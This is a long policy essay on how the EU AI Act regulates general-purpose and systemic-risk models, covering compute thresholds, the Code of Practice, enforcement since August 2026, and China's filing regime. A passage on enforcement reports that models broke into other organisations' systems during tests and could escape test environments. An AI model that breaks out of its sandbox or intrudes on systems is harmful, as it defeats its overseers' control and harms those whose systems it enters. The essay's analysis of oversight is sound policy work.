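A provider must prepare technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and on request give it to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The provider must also give downstream developers, without being asked, separate documents on the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, how to integrate it, and where its data came from and how the provider selected it. It needs a policy for complying with copyright law, including respecting rights holders who have reserved their works, and must publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside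 the EU normally has to appoint a representative inside it.

| Subject | Parliament's Article 28b, for every foundation model | The AI Act's duties for every general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify, test for and reduce foreseeable risks | No duty at this level |
| Training data | Use only governed data and examine it for bias | Describe the data and publish a summary |
| Performance and security | Reach appropriate levels and test for them | Document the testing process and results |
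| Downstream developers | Supply documentation and instructions | Supply documentation |
| Energy | Measure it, and reduce it once standards exist | Document consumption |
| Quality management and public registration | Both | Neither |
| Illegal content | Build safeguards, if the model is for generative AI | No duty at this level |

The right-hand column describes a documentation regime. If a small language model's training data included medical records, Article 28b would have required its provider to investigate whether the model repeated them. Article 53 requires the provider to describe its data and the testing it carried out, but imposes no general duty to look for such leaks. The European Commission's guidelines apply the duty to evaluate for systemic risks only to models with systemic risk. One sentence in the Commission's FAQ could suggest that every provider has this duty, but the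 guidelines are clearer.

The documents still help the software firm learn where the data came from and ask better questions. Oddly, the firm would have no equivalent right if it had built the tool on a narrow model that only ranks job applications. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that narrow models can also have biased data, yet firms that build on them still depend on contracts. Gebru and colleagues had wanted a broader category that included, for example, statistical models that a hospital could adapt to predict health risks or a government could adapt to allocate welfare. Parliament left out models with a limited set of applications because it thought they were easier to interpret.

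The European Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include using a model only internally, if the internal process is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. Its timetable allowed it to enforce the duties with fines from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Where "every model" stops

Even the European rule for all general-purpose models has a lower limit, for which the Commission uses 10²³ FLOP as an indicator. It explains that nobody could list every task such a model might perform, and that many small providers need a test they can apply easily.

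The 10²³ FLOP threshold comes from a recital that treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data. By the usual formula, a one-billion-parameter model reaches 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, and a seven-billion-parameter model after about 2.4 trillion. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the Commission's draft had used 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised the figure after concluding that its examples below 10²³ were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not consider representative of the models the Act should cover.

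A model below the figure can, in exceptional cases, fall inside the category if it performs a wide range of tasks competently, and a model above it, such as a speech transcriber, can fall outside. The Commission gives particular weight to language because a model that produces language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

The compute threshold seems a reasonable test of generality, but it is a poor test for some of the harms that motivated universal assessment. The image generator in the Commission's guidelines takes about 10²³ FLOP to train. With half the training, it would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP and its provider would probably owe no documentation, yet it might produce illegal images just as readily. The exception for unusually general models would not help much, since producing illegal images is not a sign of generality.

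### Open-source models

Article 28b would have applied to open-source models in full. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) noted that the brief by Gebru and colleagues did not discuss these models separately. The final law exempts qualifying open-source providers from preparing technical documentation for the authorities or documents for downstream developers, and from appointing an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

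A model qualifies only if its provider lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and does not charge for it. The provider must also publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. Models with systemic risk do not qualify, however open they are.

The exemption is based on the assumption that an open model is already transparent. This is true of the parameters but much less true of the data. A software firm that builds on a free model can run any test it likes on its own computers, which a customer of an online service often cannot do. But the firm has no right to the detailed account of how the developer chose and cleaned the data, which might be what it needs most to check for the planted phrase.

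### When a modifier becomes a provider

The hiring firm would be nowhere near the Commission's limit for modifications, a third of the original training compute. Suppose it trains the 3.8-billion-parameter model from the Commission's example on a million old job applications of 1,000 tokens each. One pass through them takes

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A third of the original compute is about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a thousand times more. If the firm cannot find out the original compute, it can use a third of 10²³ FLOP instead, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

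A firm that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes and new data, unless the model has systemic risk. In that case, the firm takes on all the duties of the upper tier, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that many European businesses modify existing models and that small changes should not burden them unduly.

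The rule spares those businesses, but the amount of compute used can be a poor measure of how much a change matters. A short round of training might cause the model to penalise career gaps, or remove an image generator's safeguards against producing abuse images. The firm responsible would probably not become the provider of a new model, though it would still be answerable under other laws and for any high-risk product it sold.

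### China's security assessment and filing

Universal assessment is rare outside Europe too. Schwab and colleagues examined nineteen other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found none that legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. China comes closer to universal assessment, though in an unusual way.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI apply a special procedure to services with "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning roughly that they could influence what the public thinks or move people to act. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of Chinese AI rules from the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), traces this criterion to earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. Those rules, from 2022, required such services to file their algorithms with the authorities and undergo a security assessment. In 2023, rules on synthetic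 media extended the filing duty to companies that supply the technology behind a service.

China's cybersecurity standards committee described the assessment for generative AI in a 2024 technical document, TC260-003. Providers had to sample their training data and test their model's answers for 31 listed risks. The list began with political content, such as incitement to subvert state power, and also covered discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of privacy. At least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. The assessment covers what a model has learned and what it produces, although much of it serves the state's control of speech.

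By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed national filing in China, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local regulators had also registered 435 applications that call a model already on file, a separate route open to products built on somebody else's model. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) adds 48 services and 46 applications for January and February, and a later notice from the same publisher adds 72 and 49 for March and April. If none has dropped off the register, the totals at the end of April 2026 were 868 services and 530 applications.

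The authorities completed 446 of the service filings in 2025, or between eight and nine a week. A large state can evidently run a procedure that covers far more than a handful of leading models. The totals don't show how thorough the assessments were or how many applicants failed.

In China, the trigger is whether the public can use a service, whereas the European trigger is a list of uses. A screening tool that employers use privately would probably not require a filing in China, although hiring is a high-risk use in the EU. A public chatbot that gives careers advice probably would, even if it ran on the same model. The Chinese trigger also does not depend on training compute, so a small model offered to the public can need an assessment, while a very large one kept in the laboratory may not.

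## Assessing only systemic models: the European rule

The AI Act requires a risk assessment of the large model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sold as a writing aid, but not of the small model behind the screening tool. That result depends on how lawmakers define "systemic", and the EU's definition changed within ten days in late 2023.

### How negotiators arrived at two tiers

By October 2023 the European Parliament wanted providers to assess every foundation model, while the Council wanted rules for general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses. Spain, which then chaired the Council, suggested a tiered compromise, with light duties for providers of all foundation models and heavier ones for providers of the most capable and most widely used. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares the eventual structure to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms,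 which places some duties on every platform and more on very large ones.

Negotiators considered compute thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the same analysis. The lowest threshold would have put some models in the upper tier that the Commission now considers too small to be general-purpose.

In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for models. In a joint paper, they proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct and publish model cards, short documents describing a model's abilities, limits and testing. They called this mandatory self-regulation but wanted no sanctions at first.

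The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, replied in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023). It presumed that the governments were protecting European developers such as Mistral AI. It argued that companies can ignore a code or abandon it, as X (formerly Twitter) abandoned the EU's code on disinformation, and that model cards would add little because developers already published them and nobody independent checked them. The institute also warned that the work of managing a model's flaws would fall on firms building applications, a concern that the European Digital SME Alliance had raised on behalf of 45,000 enterprises.

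The example of X is a good argument against a code with no law behind it. It is a much weaker argument against a code that helps companies meet a legal duty, because a company that leaves the code still has the duty. Negotiators eventually chose the second kind. The complaint about model cards is also fair, but it applies to any self-assessment, including the one the AI Act now requires.

On 28 November the Spanish presidency of the Council of the EU sent member states a compromise text. The draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that it had a significant impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. Meeting either threshold put a model in the upper tier, unless the provider could show that the model posed no systemic risk.

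The draft would also have required every provider of a general-purpose model, however small, to evaluate it using standardised methods. So a limited form of universal assessment was still under consideration less than two weeks before the final deal.

Negotiators reached political agreement on 8 December. They lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, which brought more large models into the upper tier. They also applied the duty to evaluate only to that tier, and made the number of business users a factor the Commission may consider when it designates a model. The last two changes favoured providers of smaller models.

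### What the Act means by systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it describes the danger that one failure will set off others until the whole system breaks down. One bank's failure can do this if other banks have lent it money. A flaw in a model could have a similar effect if thousands of products depend on it.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, analyse the definition in Article 3(65) of the AI Act. For a risk to be systemic, it must:

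- be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models;
- have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole; and
- be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the chain of firms that build on a model and use the results.

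The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. If only the leading models can find and exploit an unknown weakness in a bank's network, that is a high-impact capability. Once ordinary models can do it too, it arguably no longer is, even though the bank is in more danger than before.

The text before negotiators in December 2023, as *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes it, seemed to require both wide reach and harmful effects. Under the adopted definition, a risk can affect the market through either one. A model with 50 customers can therefore pose a systemic risk if one of them could use it to shut down a power grid.

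The requirement that a risk can spread along the value chain fits a flaw like the planted phrase in the hiring example, which passes from the laboratory to the software firm and then to every employer that buys the tool. The requirement fits a stolen or misused model less well, because an attacker who uses a model directly does not need other firms.

The reference to the EU market is also awkward. Hacker and colleagues point out that large-scale discrimination may do profound harm without an easily measurable effect on the market. They prefer to read "market" broadly, as one that EU law has built partly to protect fundamental rights. This reading is plausible because the definition lists harm to fundamental rights as a cause of market impact. A provider that wanted a narrower duty could still argue that the effect must be economic.

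### How a model enters the upper tier

Article 51 puts a model in the upper tier if technical tools such as benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model that it finds to have equivalent capabilities or impact. It can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

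Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument inadequate, the model stays in the upper tier. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model once it discovers it. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

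This right of rebuttal resembles one in the Digital Markets Act, under which the largest platforms can contest their status as "gatekeepers", whereas a platform contesting its status under the Digital Services Act has to go to court. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* suggests that negotiators may have included the rebuttal because they knew so little about the risks specific to very capable models. It seems reasonable that the provider has to make the case, since it knows far more about the model than the Commission does.

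When the Commission designates a model, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. These are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, reach in the EU market and the number of registered end users. The annex keeps the figure of 10,000 business users as the point at which a model's reach is presumed to have a high impact on that market. The Commission can amend the thresholds, including the 10²⁵ FLOP figure, by secondary legislation.

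### Two models under the rule

Suppose the writing aid takes 100 days to train, at a steady rate, and will have 300 business customers, all publishers. It passes 10²⁵ FLOP on day 20. The provider presumably planned the size of the training run, so it knew from the start that the model would pass the threshold. It therefore has to notify the Commission long before any publisher can use the model.

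Having few customers does not take the model out of the upper tier, because the presumption is about capability. Selling it only as a writing aid would probably not help either, since a publisher's employee could still ask it for help with hacking. The provider would have a better argument if the training had gone badly and the model performed far below leading models on benchmarks. If the Commission is not persuaded, the provider must assess the model for systemic risks.

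The small model took 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a fiftieth of the threshold. Suppose 12,000 businesses in the EU have registered accounts with its provider and many of them use it to screen job applicants. The Act doesn't presume that this model has high-impact capabilities, and its provider doesn't have to notify the Commission. The Commission could consider designating it as systemic, and the number of business users would count in favour of doing so.

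But the Commission would have to find that the small model had capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the leading models. The risk would also have to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and marking down people with career gaps does not qualify, because a program far simpler than a language model can do it. The small model would most likely stay in the lower tier no matter how many applicants it rejected, although the rules for hiring systems will cover the screening tool from December 2027.

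Under the November 2023 draft, the two models would have changed places.

| Version of the rule | Writing aid: 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 300 business users | Screening model: 2 × 10²³ FLOP, 12,000 business users |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of 28 November 2023 | Below both thresholds | Presumed to have a significant market impact, so in the upper tier unless the provider rebuts |
| AI Act as adopted | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so in the upper tier unless the provider rebuts | Below the compute threshold, so in the upper tier only if the Commission designates it |

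The draft might not have kept the screening model in the upper tier. Its definition of systemic risk also referred to high-impact capabilities, so the provider would have had a strong rebuttal. But the provider would have had to make that argument, whereas under the adopted Act the Commission would have to argue for including the model.

A count of registered business users can miss businesses that depend on a model indirectly. If the 12,000 employers buy their screening tool from one software firm, the laboratory might have only one registered business user, even though the employers would be just as dependent on the model. Leaving them out would miss the route by which systemic risks are expected to spread under the Act.

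### Where the definition and the test come apart

Read literally, Article 51 puts any model with high-impact capabilities in the upper tier, but Article 3(65) requires more than capability before a risk counts as systemic. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a very advanced model with near-perfect safeguards, which might pose no systemic risk. They conclude that a model belongs in the upper tier only if it has high-impact capabilities and also poses a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65).

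The rebuttal procedure supports their reading, because it lets a provider accept that its model meets the capability condition and still argue that the model poses no systemic risk. That would make no sense if capability alone determined systemic risk. But the Commission has reason to be sceptical of rebuttals that rely on safeguards, because users keep finding ways around them and someone who stole the parameters could remove them.

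A bigger difficulty is whether to count harms that less advanced models can also cause. That depends on what it means for a risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, and Hacker and colleagues consider three interpretations.

One reading is that the whole category of harm must be unique to the most advanced models. Almost nothing would then qualify, because older models could already give hackers and propagandists some help.

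Another is that the level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice has a 1% chance of breaking into a hospital's network with an older model's help and a 5% chance with a leading model's. The risk is five times as high, so it is specific to the leading model. But if both models wrongly reject 3% of qualified job applicants, that risk is not specific to the leading model, even if millions of people apply for jobs through it.

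The most generous interpretation is that the capability only has to be present in the most advanced models, even if others share it. Writing text would then qualify, and discrimination in hiring could be a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues would like the law to allow this broader reading, but they conclude that the second interpretation fits the Act best. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, one of its recitals states that systemic risks increase with capability, and the Commission's guidelines do not treat ordinary text generation as a high-impact capability.

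They think the Act is mistaken here, because less advanced models can also cause severe and widespread harm. They mention image models well behind the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures of real women and girls. They also identify a "moving target problem". When better models appear, an older one may no longer count as one of the most advanced and so may lose its systemic status, even though it is no safer and has as many users as before. The compute threshold reduces this problem, because a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP remains above it whatever anyone else releases. But its provider could still reasonably argue that the model is no longer near the frontier.

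They would separate the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which models to assess. Lawmakers could accept that a small model can pose a systemic risk and still exempt it, to spare small firms, to give developers a clear line, or to focus officials on the most likely sources of harm. Doing so would be more honest than keeping the current text, which implies that a model outside the leading group cannot pose such a risk. The change would not by itself bring the screening model into the upper tier, but lawmakers would have to defend leaving it out.

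There are other ways to define the tier. The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however advanced their technology is. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes a study on Russian disinformation, published by the Commission, that suggested a sliding scale for that law, in which more dangerous content needs a smaller audience before the risk becomes systemic.

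A sliding scale for models might cover both a hacking model with a few dozen users and a mildly biased hiring model with millions of applicants. It would also be much harder to administer than a compute threshold, which at least lets a provider know in advance whether its model is covered. Someone would have to compare the severity of a network break-in with that of an unfair rejection, and a provider often doesn't know its model's eventual audience before release.

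### What the upper tier requires

Providers in the upper tier have the baseline duties that apply to every general-purpose model, and Article 55 adds four more. They must:

- evaluate the model by standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks;
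- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, without undue delay; and
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

To satisfy the first duty, the provider of the writing aid would have to test more than its grammar. A tester might ask it for a thriller chapter in which a character breaks into a hospital's network, then check whether the chapter contained working instructions. If it did, the provider would have to reduce the risk, perhaps by retraining the model or filtering its answers. The provider would also have to protect the model's parameters, since a thief could run the model without any filter.

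Providers mostly carry out this assessment themselves, but it also benefits firms that build on their models, because the developer has looked for some of the gravest dangers. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* defends the upper tier on this ground, since it places duties on few companies but helps everyone who uses their models. That help is limited to the risks the provider examines. A software firm building a screening tool on the writing aid's model might learn that the model had passed a test on hacking and still know nothing about how it treats career gaps.

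### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission received in July 2025, gives more detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last is for providers of systemic-risk models. Providers who sign that chapter agree to write a framework for managing systemic risks and to report to the AI Office, before releasing a model, why they consider its risks acceptable.

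The Code names four risks that these providers must always consider: loss of human control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Hacker and colleagues describe the list as a compromise after a dispute over whether to focus on extreme dangers or give equal attention to harms people already suffer. Including existing harms would have made costs harder for providers to predict.

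They criticise the Code for leaving fundamental rights off its list of systemic risks. The Code does require providers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they search for further systemic risks, but the critics doubt that providers will give these risks the same attention as the listed ones. The criticism is fair, though the omission may stem partly from the Act. If a risk counts as systemic only when it is significantly higher in the most advanced models, weapons and hacking are more obvious candidates than hiring discrimination.

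The European Commission has since described the duties more broadly. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions threats to fundamental rights alongside the four risks in the Code. A provider that had tested only for those four might therefore have to explain why it tested for no others.

In the summer of 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. The Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while Meta has to demonstrate it to the Commission in some other way. Under the French, German and Italian proposal, by contrast, a developer that ignored a code would at first have faced no sanction.

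### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. In March 2026, an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information, including the summary of training content that every provider already had to publish (Bertuzzi, 2026).

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, access and evaluate models, and order providers to correct faults or reduce risks. In serious cases it can also restrict a model's availability in the EU. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be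 fined up to €600 million.

Further rules came into force on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they cover the technical means by which a provider must give access to its model, the selection of independent experts, and a provider's right to respond before the Commission fines it. The Commission can therefore bring in outside evaluators, although the Act does not require a provider to commission an audit before release.

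The AI Office exercises these powers and has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, whereas national authorities supervise most AI systems (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The European Commission has also appointed 60 experts to the Scientific Panel. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for downstream developers with complaints about a model's provider. The software firm in the hiring example could use the second channel if the laboratory refused to supply the documents it owed.

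Staffing constrains the AI Office more than its legal powers do. Before those powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, that found the planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A working paper from the Council of the European Union mentions a request for 53 more full-time posts, but these were for the office's additional role in supervising AI systems.

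Suppose that properly examining one model takes four people three months. Forty people who did nothing else could examine 40 models a year. That might be enough to cover the systemic models, as long as there are few of them, but not every general-purpose model, unless officials did little more than file the providers' reports. The shortage of staff is a practical argument for assessing only systemic models, or at least for checking the most dangerous models first.

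The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, but accounts of the date differ. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but at least some were sent earlier, because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may be that of a public statement. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions a post about the requests that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology.

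According to Mondaq, the requests came in two sets. One dealt with safety and security, and Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that its recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. It asked for those summaries and an explanation of how the companies complied with copyright law. News reports generally presented the requests as a response to the summer's hacking incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, but that explanation is incomplete.

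So most of the companies that received letters were apparently asked about documents rather than dangerous capabilities. Mätzler describes the division slightly differently, as a general request with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. On either account, only providers in the upper tier received the questions about risk, as intended under the Act.

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that those questions covered how providers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. An evaluator may find a serious flaw that the provider then ignores, so the answers about recommendations could reveal more than a certificate that testing took place.

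The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. But Mondaq reports that a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer, and that the AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient. A request is still a preliminary step, and receiving one does not mean that a company has broken the law.

By mid-September the Commission was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relied on a report by the German technology site Heise. The Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, but would not discuss particular models. Its own tests would let officials check a provider's claims without depending on the provider's choice of methods. The environments would also need the security that the summer's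 incidents showed was lacking, since a model that can break out of a developer's test environment might break out of the Commission's.

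## Whether training compute picks out the right models

The European rule relies on training compute because a provider can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do. A compute threshold is an easy-to-apply first filter that should pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. The assessment that follows should identify the dangers.

A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody may examine it until after it has done damage, whereas catching a harmless one makes the provider pay for an assessment that finds little. This is a reason to set the threshold low, at least until there are more models above it than anyone can examine properly.

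### The case for compute in 2024

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as the best first filter then available. A developer can calculate it with little effort and estimate it before training starts, early enough to protect the parameters from theft during training. A company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design. A developer who cuts compute to avoid the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. And because compute costs money, the threshold mostly spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for a training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70 million at 10²⁶, using what they call an optimistic rental price.

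The remaining reason for using training compute, that it tracks risk, is the most open to dispute. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, which tends to bring more risk. None of these links is exact. If each had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure) and the errors at each link were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

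Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". They would use it to decide which models to examine, but generally not which safeguards a model needs. They compare this screening to the way American environmental officials carry out a full risk assessment only if a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level. They would leave discrimination in hiring mainly to rules on how models are used, and privacy and copyright to rules for models of every size.

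### The case against it

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that existing thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. She says no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so it is hard to tell whether any figure is right. Better data and training methods are also making small models stronger.

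When she wrote this, Hooker headed the research arm of Cohere, a company that develops language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* turned her essay into advice for policymakers. Cohere has a stake in where the threshold falls, but a developer that only wanted less regulation would have little obvious reason to argue, as she does, that small models can be dangerous.

She points out that Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters (180 billion against 8 billion). But thresholds count compute, and Llama's developer trained it on far more text. By the usual formula, Falcon took only about five times as much compute as Llama, or about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 7 × 10²³. Both models are well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so the example shows that compute is a noisy measure, but not that the threshold misclassifies any model.

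Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker neglects the purpose of a threshold. Neither paper regards compute as an accurate measure of risk. They disagree mainly about whether models below the threshold will often be as dangerous as those above it. There was little evidence on this in 2024. Hooker noted that no deployed model had reached 10²⁶ and only a handful had reached 10²⁵.

### More computation at the time of use

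A model also uses computation each time it answers a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. This mattered less when models answered immediately. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini, "reasoning" models that write out long intermediate working before they answer. OpenAI reported that o1-mini did almost as well as o1 on competition mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the training compute of published models, thinks training o1 probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP and training o1-mini probably took less.

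Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for how much this extra computation is worth. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × extra orders of magnitude at the time of use

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP if it used 10,000 times as much computation on each answer, because that increase of four orders of magnitude is equivalent to an increase of 2.8 orders of magnitude in training computation. The screening model, trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP, would need about 270 times its normal computation per answer to perform like a model at the EU's threshold.

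The rule is rough, because Ord derives it from estimates that ranged from 0.5 to 1 and because many techniques stop benefiting from more computation at some point. Extra computation also helps most on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, so it would probably help a hacker looking for a weakness in a network more than it would help an employer ranking applicants. The hacker would also have to pay for 270 times the computation, but might need to do so for only one valuable target.

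Lawmakers can't easily add this computation to the total. The provider knows how much computation it used for training, but a customer decides later how long to let the model work. Ord points out that the threshold would then depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. He suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from working longer. That would probably have covered o1-mini, but someone would have to decide what counts as such training.

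Another approach is to control how a model is used. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict computation during use, and found that fifteen had some technical basis already in commercial use. None was adequate against a state running the model on its own computers. They also depend largely on companies that serve models to customers, so they do little about an open-weight model on somebody's own machine.

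### Distillation and GPT-5

Developers can also pass capabilities from a large model to a small one by training the small model on the large one's answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that this process, called distillation, weakens the relationship between what a model can do and the compute used in the original training run.

The AI Act allows for this only in part. One of its recitals counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but the training of the model that generates the data belongs to that model's own total. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It then uses the model to write a trillion tokens of training data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds

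2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 10²⁴ FLOP

Training a second model with 20 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens, including this data, takes another 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. This brings its total to 2.2 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter of the threshold, although it learned from a model whose training compute was more than four times the threshold.

If one company trains both a large model and a small one distilled from it, its assessment of the large model should reveal many of the dangers that the small one inherits. The same is true of o1-mini, since OpenAI also had o1 to assess. A compute threshold leaves a more serious gap when a second company does the distilling, because that company may have no model above the threshold.

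GPT-5 poses a different problem for the theory. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and continuing the trend would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute to train it because the company concentrated on post-training, the further training that follows the main run on huge amounts of text.

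GPT-5 could have used much less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, because Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵. But on that estimate, neither model would have passed 10²⁶. A crude measure does less harm when the threshold is well below the compute used for the leading models, because regulators then don't need it to rank those models correctly.

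Epoch AI counted only the final training run. GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if the experiments leading up to that run are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. So the relationship between compute and capability had weakened but not necessarily disappeared.

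In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the computation used in the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and, with one small exception, never more than about 14%. Developers have since begun to put much more computation into post-training, so this method would have missed an important source of new capability. The AI Act's broader count is harder to calculate but has turned out to be safer.

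### ESM3, a model of proteins

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This could help someone design a vaccine, and possibly a more dangerous pathogen.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that ESM3's provider should have to assess the model under the AI Act. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. They admit that these judgements are subjective and lack experimental support, and that other researchers doubt that current biological tools add much to the danger. The smallest version of ESM3 is open-weight,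 so anyone can run it without the safety filtering that the developer applies to the larger versions.

The compute figure in the paper is doubtful. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and state that its developer trained it on 771 billion tokens. The usual formula gives a very different answer:

6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (7.71 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

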